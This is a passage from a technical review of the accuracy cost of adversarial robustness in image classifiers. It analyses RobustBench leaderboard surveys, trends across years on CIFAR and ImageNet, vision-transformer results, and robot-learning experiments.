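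The paper's data on the inserted pixels suggest an exception to its conclusion that higher accuracy inevitably makes a network more sensitive in some directions. These pixels are the same in every picture, so they cannot help predict the label, and resetting them does not change standard accuracy. The network became sensitive to them because their values never varied during standard training. Engineers can remove this sensitivity without making the network less accurate.

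## Surveys of published models: how large the gap is now

To measure the accuracy loss across the field, Bunzel compared the standard accuracy of each of the 186 models on RobustBench's four main leaderboards in July 2026 with several baselines. One baseline is a standard network of the same design, or of a similar design where no published figure existed for the same one. The others come from Papers with Code, a public collection of results, and include the best and the median standard model.

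The table gives the gaps in percentage points of standard accuracy. Bunzel compared the ten most robust models only with the Papers with Code baselines, not with standard models of the same design.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean gap, same or similar design | Mean gap, same design only | Ten most robust: gap to median standard model | Ten most robust: gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
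| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 13.1 |

The choice of baseline matters most on ImageNet, where the ten most robust models are 4.6 points behind the median standard model but 13.1 behind the best. The best is CoCa, an image-text model trained on far more than ImageNet. The last two columns are meant to exclude standard models trained on extra data, but they still include CoCa's 91.0%, so the gap to the best model partly reflects extra data.

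### Two apparent exceptions

Bunzel reports two cases in which a robust model is more accurate than the standard network of matching design, by 0.39 points on ImageNet and 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, but neither result is very convincing.

The ImageNet case appears to be a standard model. The RobustBench tables from Croce and colleagues include an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison, with 76.52% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's baseline for that design is 76.13%, exactly 0.39 points lower. Bunzel's average standard accuracy for the ImageNet models, 73.12%, is also correct only if this row is one of the 30. Without it, the mean gap on ImageNet would be 8.8 points instead of 8.5.

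The CIFAR-10 case is a robust Wide ResNet-70-16 (70 layers, with 16 times the basic number of channels) that was trained with extra data and scores 95.74%. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for this design, so he compared it with the 95.34% of a much smaller one, the Wide ResNet-40-8. Two other robust networks in the same table also beat that figure, at 95.54% and 95.51%. None of the three reaches the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for a standard Wide ResNet-28-10, also a smaller network. Still, the best of them is only 0.3 points short, which suggests that robustness at this budget can come with very little loss of accuracy.

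### How the survey's design shifts the gap

Bunzel's baseline for 94 of the 184 matched models is a stand-in with a similar design rather than the same one. This probably understates the gap on CIFAR-10, because the stand-in for the large Wide ResNet-70-16 is less accurate than the smaller Wide ResNet-28-10.

On CIFAR-100, the stand-in baselines seem to overstate the gap. Bunzel places one Wide ResNet-70-16 with 75.13% standard accuracy 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the Wide ResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A standard Wide ResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Nine of the 38 models contain a Wide ResNet-70-16. If Bunzel compared all nine with 95.34%, changing their baseline to 80.75% would lower the mean gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The mean gap for models with an exact match is also 14.0 points, so that figure is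 safer.

The ImageNet baselines are networks trained with an older recipe, although a newer one gives better results. Using these baselines understates the gap for recent robust models that benefited from newer methods. For the robust ResNets of 2019 and 2020, the older recipe is the fairer comparison.

Extra training data also makes the gap look too small, because many robust models had it and their baselines did not. Bunzel counts nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models (23.7%) as using extra data. According to notes on the RobustBench leaderboard, ten more trained on one million to 50 million generated images, which the leaderboard does not mark as extra data. At least half of the models therefore had an advantage over their baselines. On CIFAR-10 the effect may be modest, since half a million extra images raised the accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' standard network by only 0.4 points.

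Small differences on ImageNet may also come from the choice of test images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) remeasures RobustBench models on one sample of 1,000 images. Eleven of them scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher in standard accuracy than on the leaderboard. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) avoids this problem by testing 55 standard and robust ImageNet models under one protocol.

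The means include models published from 2018 to 2024. Early robust models were less accurate than later ones, so the means overstate the gap for the newest models.

### The trend across years and datasets

Bunzel's yearly averages show uneven improvement. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the average standard accuracy of new robust models was 87.1% in 2018, 84.6% in 2020, 93.2% in 2023 and 91.4% in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. These averages depend on which models researchers submitted. The 2024 CIFAR-10 average, for example, includes two networks from a paper on training with less computation that score only about 86%.

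The gap is clearer when the models compared share a design. The tables of Croce and colleagues include five papers that each report a robust Wide ResNet-28-10 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trained with a budget of 8/255. The gaps below are relative to Bunzel's baselines for the same design, 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

| Year | CIFAR-10: standard / robust | CIFAR-10: gap | CIFAR-100: standard / robust | CIFAR-100: gap |
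|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87.1% / 54.9% | 8.9 points | 59.2% / 28.4% | 21.5 points |
| 2021 | 87.3% / 60.7% | 8.7 points | 62.4% / 32.1% | 18.3 points |
| 2022 | 88.6% / 61.0% | 7.4 points | 63.7% / 31.1% | 17.1 points |
| 2023 | 92.4% / 67.3% | 3.6 points | 72.6% / 38.8% | 8.2 points |
| 2024 | 92.2% / 67.7% | 3.8 points | 73.9% / 39.2% | 6.9 points |

Over five years, the gap fell by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by about two thirds on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy rose by more than ten points on both. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. On CIFAR-100, the 2021 and 2022 networks used one million generated images, while the 2023 and 2024 networks used 50 million from a better generator. The timing fits the view that a shortage of data caused much of the loss in accuracy, although the baselines were trained without generated images.

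The gap is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, but smaller relative to the number of errors a standard network makes. The 2024 network makes about 2.0 times as many errors as the standard one on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 times as many on CIFAR-100. Besides the datasets' difficulty, the amount of training data and the perturbation budget also vary. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet leaderboard uses half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR.

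### Stronger models since 2024

RobustBench has fallen behind the research. Its newest models date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10 and Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 network first on CIFAR-100.

MeanSparse led all four leaderboards in Bunzel's survey, which ranked models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also records the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced for each model. By that measure, the best MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 drops from 75.3% to 73.1%, slightly below the 73.7% of the network that MeanSparse modified, so the robustness it seemed to add under AutoAttack has disappeared.

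A more accurate and more robust network appeared outside the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-L/2, a vision transformer with 302 million parameters, using the TRADES loss and 50 million generated images. The last column gives the best standard accuracy in Bunzel's survey.

| Dataset and budget | ViT-L/2: standard | ViT-L/2: robust | Best standard model |
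|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 97.0% | 86.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.5% | 44.1% | 96.1% |

At 8/255, this robust network is only 0.2 points less accurate than a standard Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and 1.7 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. But the robust network is a much larger transformer and had 50 million more training images. Wu, Song and colleagues did not train a standard version of it for comparison, so the accuracy it lost by becoming robust is unknown.

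Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 77.2% standard accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 pictures. When nine tenths of its training pictures were generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%.

Raising the penalty weight β in the TRADES loss made Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 more robust, but it did not always have that effect. When Wu, Song and colleagues reduced β from 6 to 3, their network's standard accuracy rose from 93.1% to 94.4%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 70.7% to 71.3%.

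RobustBench's ImageNet table also lacks the largest AdvXL models described earlier, which are more accurate and more robust than any model in it.

### Why a survey cannot identify the cause

Published models differ in size, data, design and training settings all at once. In one test by Wu, Song and colleagues, ViT-B/2 reached 94.4% standard accuracy with one optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and 75.1% with another. If they had published only the second version, a survey would have recorded a gap 19 points larger, and the leaderboard's columns would not have shown why.

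A better comparison changes only the budget. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) examines ResNets that Salman and colleagues trained on ImageNet with one recipe, using five budgets in each of two norms, along with standard versions. On RobustBench, their ResNet-50 trained with the usual ImageNet budget scores 64.0%, about 12 points below Bunzel's baseline. Because all of Salman's models share a recipe, differences among them come from adversarial training. But the comparison cannot show whether the loss of accuracy would remain with more data, a larger network or a better method.

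Published models do, however, put an upper limit on the unavoidable loss of standard accuracy. ViT-L/2 combines 95.8% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 75.0% robust accuracy. Since no classifier can exceed 100%, reaching that level of robustness cannot require giving up more than 4.2 points, apart from sampling error and assuming that no stronger attack lowers the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same reasoning gives a limit of 17.5 points at 44.1% robust accuracy. The unavoidable loss could be larger at higher robust accuracy. Published models don't set a lower limit, because a future model could always close the remaining gap.

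### Robots

Benchmarks also do not show how a loss of accuracy affects performance in practice. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models for three robot tasks. Some of these researchers had concluded in an earlier study that adversarial training made robots perform worse overall. The new study tested whether larger networks, vision transformers and improved training methods had changed that.

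In the first task, a network steered a simulated car using camera images. The researchers trained networks with ℓ∞ budgets from zero to eight levels and counted how often the car left the road. In summer and winter conditions like those in the training data, most standard networks completed all 200 runs without a crash. None of the networks trained with the larger budgets could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which were absent from the training data. Croce and colleagues report a similar drop in performance on CIFAR-10. In heavy artificial fog, a standard network classified 74.4% of pictures correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 22% to 39% correctly.

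The second task was to recognise three hand gestures that control a robot. The networks had already learned from other pictures, and the researchers fine-tuned them on about 1,800 more. They measured standard accuracy on 459 newly collected pictures and robust accuracy on a separate set, with an attack of eight levels:

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
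| ResNet-50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 4 levels | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 8 levels, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Training with weight perturbation also makes small harmful changes to the network's weights, so that the network learns to tolerate them. With this method, the robust ViT-Large was 3 points more accurate than its standard version, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. It was still 5 points less accurate than the best standard network, which was smaller. As in Bunzel's survey, whether robustness reduced accuracy depends on which standard network is the baseline. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably too high.

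Some of the accuracy losses in this task seem to come from failed training. Several adversarially trained ResNets scored about 42% on the new pictures and 44% under attack, close to what a program would score by always answering "idle", the most common gesture.

In the third task, a robot chose one of seven movements from laser measurements of its surroundings. Robust training aimed to guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into an obstacle, under increasingly strict definitions of an obstacle. The widest network was right 85.2% of the time after standard training, 78.7% with the mildest guarantee and 53.9% with the strictest. Making the network about 16 times as large improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. Earlier tests on a physical robot had suggested that it needed more than 80% accuracy to work acceptably, and no network with a guarantee reached that level.
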